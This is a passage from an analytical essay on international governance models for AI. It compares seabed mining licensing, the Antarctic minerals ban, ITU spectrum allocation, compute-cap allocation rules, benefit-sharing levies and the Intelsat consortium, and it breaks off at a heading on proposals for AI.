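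Environmental thresholds are another open issue. These are numerical limits on harm, such as how much sediment a mining machine may stir up or how much noise it may make. The Philippines said the limits must be set before any mining starts. Brazil worried that there is too little science to set some of them. Liability for damage, the rights of nearby coastal states and the protection of underwater cultural heritage are also unsettled.

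Under the 1994 Agreement, a state whose company intends to apply for an exploitation contract can request that the Council finish the regulations within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the application using whatever rules and principles it has. Nauru made this request in June 2021 on behalf of NORI. The deadline passed in July 2023 without any regulations. The Council responded with decisions on how to interpret the rule and a new timetable for adopting the regulations in 2025. It missed that date too, but had still received no application for exploitation, so the meaning of "provisionally approve" remained untested.

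A deadline does little to make the Council adopt mining regulations, because UNCLOS requires it to adopt them by consensus. One member can delay the rules, but refusing a licence that the Commission has recommended takes at least two-thirds of those voting. States that distrust mining therefore have good reason to object while the rules are still being negotiated.

The 46 states that want a moratorium or pause argue mainly that scientists know too little about deep-sea ecosystems to judge what mining would do to them, and that some of the damage may be permanent. France wants impact studies before any mining. The Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, a group of environmental organisations, adds that the Authority is not ready to regulate mining because it is unable to regulate contractors during exploration.

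China and Russia want the rules adopted soon. China argues that finished regulations are the best response to companies that seek permission elsewhere, and that early adoption would increase confidence in the Authority. Supporters can also cite the 1994 Agreement, which calls for "timely elaboration" of the exploitation rules. Contractors blame the lack of rules for a slowdown in exploration. This slowdown is also a problem for the states that want more science first, because contractors collect much of the data.

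The case for waiting seems stronger on environmental grounds, since damage to the seabed could last far longer than any delay to the rules. But counting the states on each side oversimplifies the division, because France, Germany and the United Kingdom support a pause and also sponsor exploration contracts. In July 2026 the Council extended a German contract. An exclusive right to explore is useful even to a government that doesn't want anybody to mine yet, because it keeps others off the site. The Council asked its Secretariat for a draft roadmap by the end of October 2026 and will take up the regulations again in March 2027.

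### A licensing system that became a ban

States can also finish a licensing system and then abandon it. In June 1988, after six years of talks, the countries that govern Antarctica under the Antarctic Treaty adopted a Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities. Much of it resembled the seabed procedure. A company would need a sponsoring state, could prospect without a permit, and would get exclusive rights to a site along with permission to explore it. Before any exploration, a commission would have to agree by consensus to open the area. The system was complete except for liability for damage, which the negotiators left to a later protocol.

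Nineteen states signed the convention and none ratified it. It needed 16 ratifications to enter into force, in effect including one from every state with a territorial claim in Antarctica. In 1989 two of those states, Australia and France, refused to ratify it and called for a wilderness reserve instead. Two oil spills that year helped their case, one from a supply ship off the Antarctic Peninsula and the other from the tanker *Exxon Valdez* in Alaska. In October 1991 the treaty states signed the Madrid Protocol, whose article 7 prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research. The ban took effect in 1998 and has no expiry date.

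The 46 states might take some encouragement from this, but nobody was close to mining Antarctica in 1991, so the ban cost existing businesses very little. The seabed has 21 contractors, some of which have been exploring for 25 years. A ban on frontier AI would cost businesses far more than a mining ban in either place, because AI developers already have products and customers.

The Antarctic convention took six years to negotiate, but two governments stopped it by refusing to give the ratification it needed. An AI treaty would presumably need ratification by the United States and China, so either could block it.

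### Concessions and permits

A driving licence is a permit. Anyone who passes the test can have one, and issuing it takes nothing away from other drivers. A New York taxi medallion, which allows a cab to pick up passengers in the street, is closer to a concession because the city, under a 1937 law, issues only a limited number. By 2014 medallions were selling for more than a million dollars, but the price then collapsed as Uber and similar companies carried passengers without them.

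An authority that issues concessions must decide whether each applicant meets the conditions, as it would for a permit, but it must also choose among qualified applicants and decide how much each one gets and for how long. Most of the seabed procedure deals with these additional decisions. The division of the site, the relinquishment schedule and the rules against monopolies would have no purpose if any competent company could mine wherever it liked. The safety and environmental checks would still make sense, and they are the part that most resembles a permit.

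The seabed regime needs concessions because once one contractor takes a nodule, no other can. By contrast, one developer's training run does not prevent another's, and a finished model does not make the next one less useful, although the next one may earn less.

An authority could still create an exclusive right, such as the sole right to build medical models or to serve a particular country. Patents already create exclusive rights over things that many people could use at once, and governments accept the drawbacks because patents encourage people to invent and to publish their inventions. A monopoly on medical AI would need its own justification, and it is hard to think of one that patients would accept.

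A cap is a more plausible basis for AI concessions. Governments could limit the number of frontier developers or the total amount of training compute, then divide up what the limit allows. They might do this to give safety research time to catch up, or to keep the combined risk from all developers tolerable. Raising money would be a poor reason for a cap, because a tax can do that without creating scarcity. Governments would need to justify the cap before discussing how to allocate shares of it.

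### Dividing a capped amount of compute

Suppose a treaty caps the world's training compute at 100 units a year. Three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, are based in countries A, B and C. Country D has no developer. All the figures are invented.

| | Alder (A) | Birch (B) | Cedar (C) | Country D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units wanted | 80 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Units used last year | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
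| Value of a unit to the developer | $5m | $4m | $6m | – |
| Country's population | 300m | 1,000m | 100m | 600m |

The developers want 180 units between them, so somebody will be disappointed. Four ways of allocating the 100 units give very different results.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served (Alder applies first, then Birch) | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Past use | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
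| Auction | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Population | 15 | 50 | 5 | 30 |

First come, first served favours whoever has plans and lawyers ready, in this case Alder. Cedar gets nothing, although it would make the best use of the compute. Allocation by past use favours established developers over growing ones and rewards anyone who rushes to expand before the treaty takes effect.

In the auction, Cedar bids $6 million a unit and gets all 40 units it wants. Alder takes the remaining 60 and would buy more at $5 million, so demand meets the cap at that price. If every winner pays it, the authority collects $500 million. Under the other three rules, the authority collects nothing and the recipients of the units get that $500 million in value. Alder gets $400 million of it under first come, first served, while country D, which has no developers, gets $150 million under the population rule.

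If holders can resell their units, all four rules lead to the same use of compute and differ only in the payments. Under the population rule, for example, B sells its 50 units and D its 30, while Alder buys 45 and Cedar buys 35. Alder ends up with 60 and Cedar with 40, as in the auction. The economist Ronald Coase made a similar argument about radio frequencies in 1959. An authority that allowed trading could therefore choose its rule mainly by who ought to get the money.

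That conclusion does not fully hold for AI. A government may forbid its developer to sell compute rights to a rival power at any price. A rich developer might buy units to keep them from competitors, so the authority would need anti-monopoly rules like those being negotiated for the seabed. Training runs are also hard to divide. If Cedar's next model needs 40 units, an allocation of 10 is almost worthless unless Cedar can buy the other 30.

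The seabed regime allocates sites first come, first served and sets aside half of each one. Under the same method, Alder would apply for 80 units and keep 40, Birch would apply for the last 20 and keep 10, and the other 50 would go into a pool for developing countries. D could claim units from the pool, but it would need a foreign partner to use them, and that partner might well be Alder. Nauru has a similar arrangement with The Metals Company.

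How much each country gained or lost would depend heavily on the allocation rule. The United States has about 4% of the world's people but three quarters of the compute counted by the UN scientific panel. It would receive a large share under a rule based on past use and a very small one under a rule based on population, while the reverse would be true for India.

### Orbits and radio frequencies

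Radio frequencies resemble compute more than nodules do, because using a frequency does not deplete it. But two transmitters on the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other, which is a physical reason to give one of them priority. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, coordinates the frequencies and orbits that satellites use. Article 44 of its constitution describes them as "limited natural resources" to which countries should have equitable access.

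For most satellites, the ITU's system is broadly first come, first served. A government files a claim on behalf of an operator, and later applicants must avoid interfering with earlier ones. The claim lapses if the operator doesn't bring the frequencies into use within seven years. The ITU charges for processing claims but collects no rent.

Developing countries objected that early arrivals would take the best places in the geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where a satellite stays over the same point on the ground. In 1988 an ITU conference therefore completed a plan that reserved a position and certain frequencies for each member country. Countries can keep these reservations without having a satellite. National governments control transmitters on their own territory, and many auction the rights to use frequencies, as the United States has done since 1994.

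International concessions can thus combine several methods, and states have tolerated the combination for decades. The ITU's seven-year limit also seems better suited to a fast-moving industry than the Authority's repeated extensions, but it has not prevented speculation. Around 1990 Tonga, with about 100,000 people, claimed 16 orbital positions, secured six after other countries protested, and rented them to foreign companies. Giving every country a compute quota would encourage countries to rent out their quotas in the same way.

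Operators usually have a selfish reason to cooperate with the ITU, because one that ignores its system risks interference with its own signals. An AI authority would lack this advantage, since a developer that exceeded its compute quota would get a better model.

### Whether an authority could keep up

Perhaps the most obvious objection to this model is that AI moves too fast for it. The Authority was established 27 years after Pardo's speech, and the exploitation regulations have taken another 12 or 13 years so far. Work on them began before Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, while Nauru's two-year deadline was still running.

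A compute cap agreed early in a negotiation like the one in Kingston would be obsolete by the end. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At fourfold a year, the largest training run would be about 17 million times as large after 12 years. The cap could also become too lenient, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute.

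A common reply is that a treaty can settle the principles and leave the numbers to a faster procedure. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, works this way. If its parties fail to reach consensus, they can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind every party without another ratification. The original protocol would have halved the use of certain chemicals by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to end that use in developed countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996.

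The Authority's slowness in writing seabed mining rules may also be a poor guide to AI, because it has faced so little pressure to finish them. The 1994 Agreement required it to take account of "the prolonged delay in commercial deep seabed mining" when writing its rules. Governments would have a stronger reason to hurry if they could see an industry growing every month.

Still, delegating the details does not always make them easier to settle. The Authority is moving many technical matters out of the exploitation regulations and into separate standards, which the Commission prepares. By March 2026 it had developed only a few, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, and delegates were arguing about which ones had to be ready before mining could start. The parties to the Montreal Protocol could revise their limits quickly because they had already agreed to cut the chemicals, but the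 Authority's members have not agreed on whether mining should begin. An AI authority could adjust a compute cap every year by majority vote, but only after its members had agreed to have a cap.

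## Collecting and sharing the proceeds

In the example of a compute cap, only the auction raised money for the authority. The International Seabed Authority doesn't hold auctions, so it will have to charge miners after giving them their sites, and its members will have to agree on who gets the revenue. They have worked on both problems for years, although no mines are operating yet.

### What a miner would pay

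The 1994 Agreement sets out principles for charging miners but no rates. Payments must be fair to both the contractor and the Authority, and the system should not be complicated. Rates should be within the range that miners pay for similar minerals on land, so that neither kind of mine has an artificial advantage. The Agreement suggests a royalty, or a royalty combined with a share of profits.

A royalty is a percentage of the value of what a company extracts, while a profit share is a percentage of what it has left after costs. A mine that lifts 3 million tonnes of nodules a year, with $500 of recoverable metal in each tonne, would have sales of $1.5 billion. If it cost $1.2 billion a year to run, its profit would be $300 million, and a 6% royalty and a 30% profit share would each bring in $90 million. If costs rose to $1.5 billion, the company would make no profit, so the profit share would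 bring in nothing, but the royalty would still bring in $90 million. If metal prices doubled instead, the royalty would bring in $180 million and the profit share $540 million. A royalty is easier to check, because an inspector can weigh and test a cargo but has to rely on the company's accounts for its costs.

The negotiators have made a royalty the main payment. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported in March 2026 that it would be a percentage of the total value of the metals in the nodules, adjusted for metal lost in processing. The Authority would have to estimate that value until a market for nodules develops. Members have not agreed on the percentage. Economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who advised the Authority modelled a royalty of 2% in a mine's early years and 6% later. Negotiators have also considered rates that rise with metal prices.

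UNCLOS does fix a royalty for coastal states that exploit their continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore. Under article 82, a state pays nothing for the first five years of production at a site, then 1% of the value or volume of production in the sixth year. The rate rises by one percentage point a year to a maximum of 7%. The Authority passes the money to other states. According to the NUS Centre for International Law, a 2021 study for the Authority concluded that these payments must stay separate from the proceeds of the Area. The rates show that states could agree on actual numbers when production so far from shore was a distant prospect.

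Miners in the Area would also pay tax to their sponsoring states, which might compete to attract them by setting very low taxes. The draft therefore includes an "equalisation measure", which charges contractors a share of their profits, minus certain payments to their sponsors. Suppose the share were 25% and two contractors each made a profit of $200 million. Each would owe the Authority $50 million before deductions. A contractor that had paid its sponsor $10 million would owe $40 million, and one that had paid $45 million would owe $5 million.

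The measure is meant to make a contractor's total tax burden similar to that of mining on land. Southern Fried Science, a marine science blog, uses a target effective tax rate of 43% to explain it. A sponsor that offered a tax holiday would gain little, because the Authority would collect what the sponsor had given up. The measure also gives sponsors a reason to raise their taxes to the level the Authority will credit, since the contractor would pay about the same either way. That would stop sponsors from competing to offer the lowest taxes, but it would leave less money for the Authority to share with other countries.

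Two further charges are under discussion. One is a share of the gain when a company sells its rights under a contract, which governments commonly tax when a mine on land changes hands. Without this charge, a company could make a large profit from the common heritage by selling its licence before mining anything. Council members broadly agreed in March 2026 to include it. The other is a royalty for environmental damage, which many delegates supported, though some thought there was too little evidence to calculate it. Setting the royalty at zero would also imply an estimate of the damage, and that estimate would almost certainly be wrong. Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt (2025), uses a natural capital approach in its economic analysis of mining in the Area, which means it treats ecosystems as assets. On that approach, royalties benefit humanity only to the extent that they exceed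 the value of what mining destroys.

### Dividing the money among states

Article 173 of UNCLOS requires the Authority to pay its administrative expenses first. The remainder may go to benefit-sharing, to the Enterprise, or to developing countries that lose income because of seabed mining. The Assembly approved a budget of $30.7 million for 2027 and 2028 together, so the first $15 million or so of annual revenue would replace the contributions that member states now make. The International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026) shows that 49 members were at least two years behind on these contributions, and six of those had never paid anything.

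Sharing the remainder in proportion to population would be simplest, but article 140 requires particular consideration for developing states, so the formulas under discussion also take income into account. In *A Framework for the Common Heritage Fund*, a report written in response to an Assembly request, Cooper proposes basing each country's payment on the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of its share of world population and the inverse of its income per head, with an adjustment for vulnerability to shocks.

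The square root has a large effect on each country's share. Leaving aside the vulnerability adjustment, if two countries had the same income per head but one had nine times as many people, the larger country would get three times as much money, or 75% of their combined total. The smaller country would therefore get three times as much per person. If two countries had equal populations but one had four times the income per head, the richer one would get half as much as the other. The formula favors small island states, several of which sponsor contractors, and disadvantages populous countries such as India and Nigeria. This is a problem for any advocate of common heritage who thinks each person has an equal claim.

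States also disagree about whether to send the money directly to governments or put it in a common heritage fund that would pay for projects. In Cooper's design, the formula would set only the maximum each country could receive, and a country would have to submit an acceptable proposal to get any money. Grants of up to $15,000 would help countries prepare their applications, and the fund would aim to decide within 120 days. The fund would set aside a fifth of the money for especially promising projects, and a separate programme would finance training and research centres.

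The Pew Charitable Trusts objected in July 2026 that applying for grants could feel very different from receiving money that belongs to states by right. That objection is good in principle, but the case for a fund is mostly practical. If $75 million were left after expenses, direct payments would average about $440,000 for each of the Authority's 171 member states, whereas a fund could concentrate the money on a few projects that need a minimum scale, such as a research centre. The Finance Committee discussed both options in July without choosing one and is due to present a comparison to the Council in 2027.

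### Compensation, and the fear of "little money"

New metal from the seabed would push down prices, which would hurt countries that mine the same metals on land. The 1994 Agreement provides for an economic assistance fund to help developing countries whose economies suffer seriously as a result. The fund can draw only on voluntary contributions and on contractors' payments that remain after the Authority covers its expenses. An Economic Planning Commission is supposed to assess the damage, but in July 2026 the Council again failed to agree on how to elect the Commission's members.

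Compensation claims could be large. Oceans North, a conservation group, told the Council that in a consultants' model, land-based producers lose $1.9 billion in a peak year of seabed mining. That loss "far exceeds" the Authority's potential revenue for the year. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that the group named South Africa, Indonesia, the Philippines and the Democratic Republic of the Congo as countries that could each lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in mining taxes. Oceans North concluded that the Authority could not pay compensation and still have a surplus to share.

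The estimate depends on how much mining takes place and how far prices fall, and Oceans North favours caution about mining in any case. Buyers of the metal would gain much of what land-based miners lose through lower prices. But most buyers are in richer countries, and the Authority has no way to charge them. A regime meant to favour developing countries could therefore leave some of them worse off.

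During the July session, one delegate worried that mining might earn the Authority "little money", which would make it hard to design a sound way of sharing it. The forecasts are weak evidence of how much mining would earn. In March, delegates had questioned a financial model presented to the Council because it relied on an optimistic scenario intended for investors. An observer also cited a report in which 82 financial institutions, managing about €24 trillion, expressed reservations about investing in seabed mining.

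### Charging for the use of information

One party's use of genetic information, like its use of a model's weights, leaves no less for others, so treaties on genetic material and data are a better guide to charging for AI than the seabed regime. The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, or Plant Treaty, covers seeds that breeders obtain from a shared pool of public collections. The Cali Fund, set up under the Convention on Biological Diversity, covers digital records of DNA and similar data. The agreement on marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, known as the BBNJ or High Seas Agreement, covers genetic material and data from the high seas and the Area. The World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement provides for an annex on sharing samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens.

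| Regime | What triggers payment | Rate or share | Binding? | Collected from users | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant Treaty | Selling a variety bred from pool material that others cannot freely use for breeding | 0.77% of sales | Yes, by contract | Very little | In force; talks on reform unfinished after a November 2025 meeting |
| Cali Fund | Being a large enough company in a sector that uses genetic data | 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue | No | $1,000 in the first reported payment, November 2025 | Open since February 2025 |
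| BBNJ Agreement | At first, being a developed country that has joined | Half of that country's contribution to the agreement's budget | Yes, on states | None | In force since January; first conference due in early 2027 |
| Pandemic Agreement annex | A pandemic emergency, with annual payments as well | 20% of production of vaccines, drugs and tests, at least half of it free | By contract with manufacturers that take part | None | Agreement adopted in May 2025; target date for the annex was May 2026 |

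The Plant Treaty has the longest record. Since 2006, breeders who take seeds from the treaty's pool have signed a standard contract. If a breeder sells a new variety and restricts others from using it for research and breeding, usually with a patent, it owes 0.77% of sales (1.1% less a 30% deduction). If others can breed from the variety freely, payment is voluntary. A breeder can instead pay 0.5% of all its sales of the crop, whether or not a variety contains material from the pool.

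In 2018 Nunhems, a Dutch vegetable seed company, paid a charge of about $119,000 on ten new varieties. Payments like this have been rare, and most of the treaty's benefit-sharing money has come from governments. One reason is that breeding a variety can take more than ten years. Breeders can also avoid the charge by using their own collections or by leaving the new variety open to other breeders. An open variety is itself a shared benefit, but it brings in no money for farmers in poor countries.

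An AI developer would be even harder to charge in this way. Its model may have learned from billions of documents, and nobody can say how much any one of them contributed to a particular sale. The Cali Fund avoids this problem by not tracing sales to their sources. Governments agreed in 2024 that a company in a listed sector should pay if it exceeds two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in annual sales and $5 million in annual profit. These sectors include drugs, cosmetics, plant breeding and AI services related to genetic data. At least half of the money is meant for indigenous peoples and local communities.

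The weakness of the Cali Fund is that companies "should" pay into it but don't have to. A company that pays is at a small disadvantage against competitors that don't, and it gets little in return beyond goodwill. The first reported contribution was $1,000 from TierraViva AI, a British start-up. A government could make payment compulsory for its own companies, but it would then worry about them losing ground to competitors that don't pay.

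The BBNJ Agreement begins by charging governments. Its members may later agree to charge users, such as through a percentage of sales or payments when a product reaches certain milestones. A member can delay the new arrangement for up to four years. Charging governments first raises some money before members settle the difficult questions, but it means that taxpayers pay for benefits that companies receive.

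Under the Pandemic Agreement, participating manufacturers would set aside 20% of their production during a pandemic emergency for the World Health Organization. They would donate at least half of that and sell the rest at affordable prices. Sharing products instead of money makes sense here because in 2021 many countries could not buy vaccines even when they had the money. States left the details to an annex and agreed that nobody could sign the agreement until they had adopted the annex.

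An older arrangement for influenza is more encouraging. Since 2012, manufacturers that use the World Health Organization's network of influenza laboratories have shared an annual bill of about $28 million, half of the network's estimated running costs, and they have paid most of it. The framework isn't a treaty, but the companies are few and easy to identify, they need what the laboratories supply, and the total is fixed in advance. The leading AI developers are also few and easy to identify, so an authority that offered them something they needed, such as access to foreign markets, might be able to collect a similar charge.

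### Proposals for AI

The first detailed proposal for sharing the profits of AI was *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, mostly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It suggested that AI developers sign a binding promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits, with no international authority involved. The rate would depend on a company's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The table gives the paper's illustrative brackets, with dollar amounts that assume a gross world product of $120 trillion.

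| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | In dollars | Rate on profit within the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Over 10% | Over $12 trillion | 50% |

The brackets work like those of an income tax. A company with a profit of $200 billion would pay 1% of the last $80 billion, or $800 million. A company with a profit of $2.4 trillion, far more than any company has ever made, would pay about $251 billion.

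O'Keefe and colleagues wanted companies to sign early, while such profits were still hypothetical. A company gives up little by signing if it thinks it will probably never have to pay, and it may earn goodwill with governments and employees. But a company rich enough to owe $251 billion could also afford to fight the contract in court or lobby for a law that released it. Licensing could help, because an authority could make the clause a condition of a licence and suspend the licence of a company that didn't pay.

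*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Claire Dennis and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, compares several ways to share the benefits of AI. Developers or their governments could share the proceeds, give other countries access to AI models, or provide the resources needed to build and adapt them, such as compute, data and training for engineers. The choice depends on the aim. Money lets a poor country buy what it needs most, which may be clean water. Access to a good model could help its doctors and teachers immediately, but leaves it dependent on a foreign supplier. Compute and skills offer more independence, but are of limited use where the electricity supply is unreliable.

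### A mine and an AI company compared

Press reports put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at about $13 billion. The table applies the Cali Fund's rate to that figure, compares the result with royalties from the imaginary mine, and divides each among 8.3 billion people. The last row applies the higher seabed rate to OpenAI's revenue.

| | Annual sales | Rate | Proceeds | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine, early years | $1.5 billion | 2% | $30 million | 0.4 cents |
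| Mine, later years | $1.5 billion | 6% | $90 million | 1.1 cents |
| OpenAI at the Cali rate | $13 billion | 0.1% | $13 million | 0.2 cents |
| OpenAI at the seabed rate | $13 billion | 6% | $780 million | 9.4 cents |

These sums are tiny, even before the cost of collecting and distributing them. The Authority's present budget would consume about half of the mine's royalty in the early years. Giving everyone in the world one dollar a year would cost $8.3 billion annually. Raising that much would require $8.3 trillion in annual sales at the Cali rate, but only $138 billion at 6%, which is plausible for the AI industry as a whole. If the $780 million all went to the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty, each would get only about a dollar.

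AI revenue is growing quickly, so a calculation based on 2025 figures understates what a levy might raise later. The $251 billion from the Windfall Clause would come to about $30 for each person in the world, which would matter a lot to the poorest. But the clause would raise nothing from a company with profits below $120 billion. For the next few years at least, a levy at the rates states have accepted for genetic data would be mainly symbolic, and access to useful models would probably be worth more to most people than their share of the money.

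### Objections to a levy

Companies often say that a levy would deter investment. How much depends on what the levy is charged on. A company with sales of $100 million and costs of $97 million makes a profit of $3 million, which a 6% royalty on sales would turn into a $3 million loss. AI developers that spend more than they earn, as OpenAI did in 2025, would have to borrow to pay a charge on revenue. A charge on very high profits deters less investment, because a project that earns them would usually be worthwhile even after the charge. Norway taxes oil profits at 78%, and companies continue to drill there, partly because they can deduct their investment.

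However, an AI company can build its next data centre in another country, whereas Norway's oil and the seabed's nodules cannot move. A levy by a few countries would therefore have to be low, while one that included all the main locations for AI could be considerably higher. For the same reason, a levy is unlikely to raise much unless the United States takes part.

A company can also shift its profits without moving anything physical. It might assign its model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have its other subsidiaries pay large fees to use it. Seabed miners could do something similar by overpaying related companies for ships and processing. The International Seabed Authority's *Further Revised Consolidated Text* (2026) contains a general rule against avoidance and a rule that would let the Authority adjust the prices related companies charge each other. Such rules help, but tax authorities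 have struggled to apply them to intangible assets such as software, which often have no market price.

A charge on sales to customers in each country would be harder to avoid. Britain has charged 2% on the revenue of large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces since 2020. Governments have also agreed on a global minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinationals, which resembles the seabed regime's equalisation measure but applies to ordinary companies. The method is therefore feasible, but in January 2026 the United States secured an exemption from the minimum tax's main rules for groups with American parent companies. Those groups include most of the leading AI developers.

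The objection that sharing is dangerous applies only to some kinds of sharing. A model that can help design a vaccine may also help someone design a pathogen, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that spreading AI resources could spread dangerous capabilities. Sending money to a health ministry carries almost none of this risk. Access to a model on the developer's servers carries some, but the developer can monitor use, refuse certain requests and close an account. Chips and model weights are much harder to control once they are abroad. An authority could therefore start with money and supervised access, and share chips or weights only where it had good reason to trust the recipient's safeguards. But the safest forms of sharing also leave poorer countries most dependent on the developers.

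## An authority that exploits the resource itself

An authority that taxes AI companies has to work out what each one owes and then collect it. If it developed and sold AI itself, it would own the proceeds and have no licences to allocate. But it would need capital, technology and competent managers, which a licensing body can leave to the companies it licenses. States have planned an international business of this kind to mine the seabed and built one for satellite communications.

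### The Enterprise

In 1971 thirteen Latin American and Caribbean states proposed an international body that would mine the seabed itself. In a working paper quoted by Egede and Charles, they argued that mankind, as the owner, should take part directly in exploiting the Area, and that joint ventures and profit-sharing were truer to the common heritage than issuing licences. Industrialised states wanted licences for their own companies, and in 1982 UNCLOS provided for both. Companies would mine under contract, and the Enterprise would mine alongside them, with access to sites the companies had surveyed and handed over.

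The Enterprise was designed to operate as a company. The United Nations' *Annex IV. Statute of the Enterprise*, which is part of UNCLOS, gives it a director-general, a 15-member board, the power to borrow and ownership of whatever it mines. It must follow "sound commercial principles" and may not give non-commercial discounts, so poorer countries would gain from its profits rather than from cheap metal. For up to ten years after starting production, it would keep all its income and owe the Authority nothing.

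Members were to finance one complete mine for the Enterprise, including the processing and marketing of the metal. They would lend half the money interest-free and guarantee the Enterprise's debts for the other half, each in proportion to its contribution to the UN budget. If the mine had cost $1 billion, a state that paid a quarter of the UN budget, as the United States did in 1982, would have lent $125 million and guaranteed another $125 million. Contractors also had to sell the Enterprise their mining technology on fair commercial terms if it could not buy something equivalent on the open market.

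An American mining company would have had to equip a competitor that its government was helping to finance. The funding would have given the government little control over that competitor, because the Assembly, where every state has one vote, was to elect the competitor's board.

The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) removed nearly all of this support. No state has to finance the Enterprise, and the 1982 rule on selling it technology no longer applies. The Enterprise has the same obligations as any other contractor and must begin with joint ventures. Until the Enterprise becomes independent, the Authority's Secretariat performs its functions, which are mostly to study metal markets, technology and possible partners. When the Council receives an application for a joint venture with the Enterprise, or approves another party's plan to mine, it must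 consider making the Enterprise independent, but neither has happened yet.

In May 2026 the Enterprise consisted of an interim director-general and one research assistant, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Report on activities related to the Enterprise* (2026). The interim director-general, Eden Charles, who also co-wrote the history by Egede and Charles, reported "very encouraging" talks with a possible partner interested in everything from exploration to selling the metal. In a joint venture, the partner would provide the capital and technology, and the Enterprise would provide reserved sites. Some potential partners are reluctant to go ahead without exploitation regulations. Charles also warned that applications made outside UNCLOS overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres of the reserved sites, more than the largest area one contractor could mine under the draft rules.

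The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that many delegates praised his work when the Council discussed it in July, but France called some of the preparations premature. Russia and India pointed out that nobody has defined "sound commercial principles", the test a joint venture must pass before the Enterprise can become independent.

The African Group has long argued that most developing countries can take part in seabed mining only through the Enterprise. The argument is reasonable, since few of them have a mining company to sponsor. But a joint venture in which the partner supplies everything except the site is fairly close to a licence paid for in shares. The Enterprise would get a share of the profits, some influence over management, and training for its staff. An AI authority could expect these benefits only if it had something comparable to a reserved site to offer, such as part of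 a capped supply of compute.

### Intelsat

The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, itself owned and operated a worldwide satellite network for more than three decades. This account of its history draws mainly on Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar.

In 1962 the US Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to build a global satellite system with other countries. The United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and it wanted a success that would impress developing countries. It also wanted to forestall the telephone company AT&T, which planned its own network that would probably have served only rich countries. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim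 agreements creating Intelsat. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology. The first satellite went up in 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

Intelsat's members put up the capital, paid to use the satellites and received a return on their investment. Their shares depended on how much they were expected to use the system, which made arguments about price less bitter. If Intelsat overcharged its users by $100 million, a country with 10% of the traffic and 10% of the shares paid $10 million of that and got $10 million back as an owner. On the seabed, by contrast, the miners will pay and other people will receive the money, so every increase in the royalty makes the miners poorer.

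Votes also depended on use. The United States made the most international telephone calls and began with 60.1% of the votes, and the interim agreements guaranteed that it would always have at least 50.5%. But important decisions needed another 12.5% beyond the American votes. For some of them, including budgets and launches, this requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but could not block it if those three sided with the Americans. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

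The allies accepted these terms partly because the United States had promised to renegotiate them. The definitive agreements, which came into force in February 1973, capped the American share of the votes at 40%, however much the country used the system, and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979. They also created an assembly in which each country had one vote, but a board whose membership was based on shareholdings ran the business.

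Poorer countries had no part in the first negotiations. The Americans avoided the United Nations because they expected it to insist on one vote per country. But they left membership of Intelsat open, and many developing countries later joined. The preamble to the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) says satellite communications should be available "on a global and non-discriminatory basis". Intelsat could not charge more on little-used routes, which would otherwise have been much more expensive. It also chose geostationary satellites, which needed simpler and cheaper ground stations than the system AT&T had in mind.

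Several conditions made this possible. The US government controlled the only rockets available to the allies, and the Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system before realising that they could not. The Americans needed other countries to allow ground stations and agree on radio frequencies. Everyone wanted the service, and a telephone network becomes more useful to its existing members as others join. AI mostly lacks this network effect, because a government's model does not improve when a rival gets one too.

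Competition then undermined Intelsat's rule of charging everyone the same price. Suppose a circuit costs $1,000 to provide on a busy route and $3,000 on a quiet one, and Intelsat has 80 busy circuits and 20 quiet ones. It can cover its costs by charging $1,400 for each. A rival that serves only the busy route can charge $1,200 and make a profit. If the rival takes half the busy circuits, Intelsat's average cost rises to about $1,670, and Intelsat must either raise its price and lose more customers or stop charging everyone the same.

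The figures are invented, but Intelsat did face domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional systems in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. It had to cut prices in rich countries and, under its rules, in poor countries too. After the Cold War the United States also had less reason to court developing countries. With rich members no longer supporting the arrangement, Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

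Intelsat is a much better precedent than the Enterprise as a business, but a weaker one for sharing wealth, because its profits went to its investors. Poorer countries benefited mainly from affordable access, and only as long as richer members were willing to keep the pricing rule.

### Three proposals for AI

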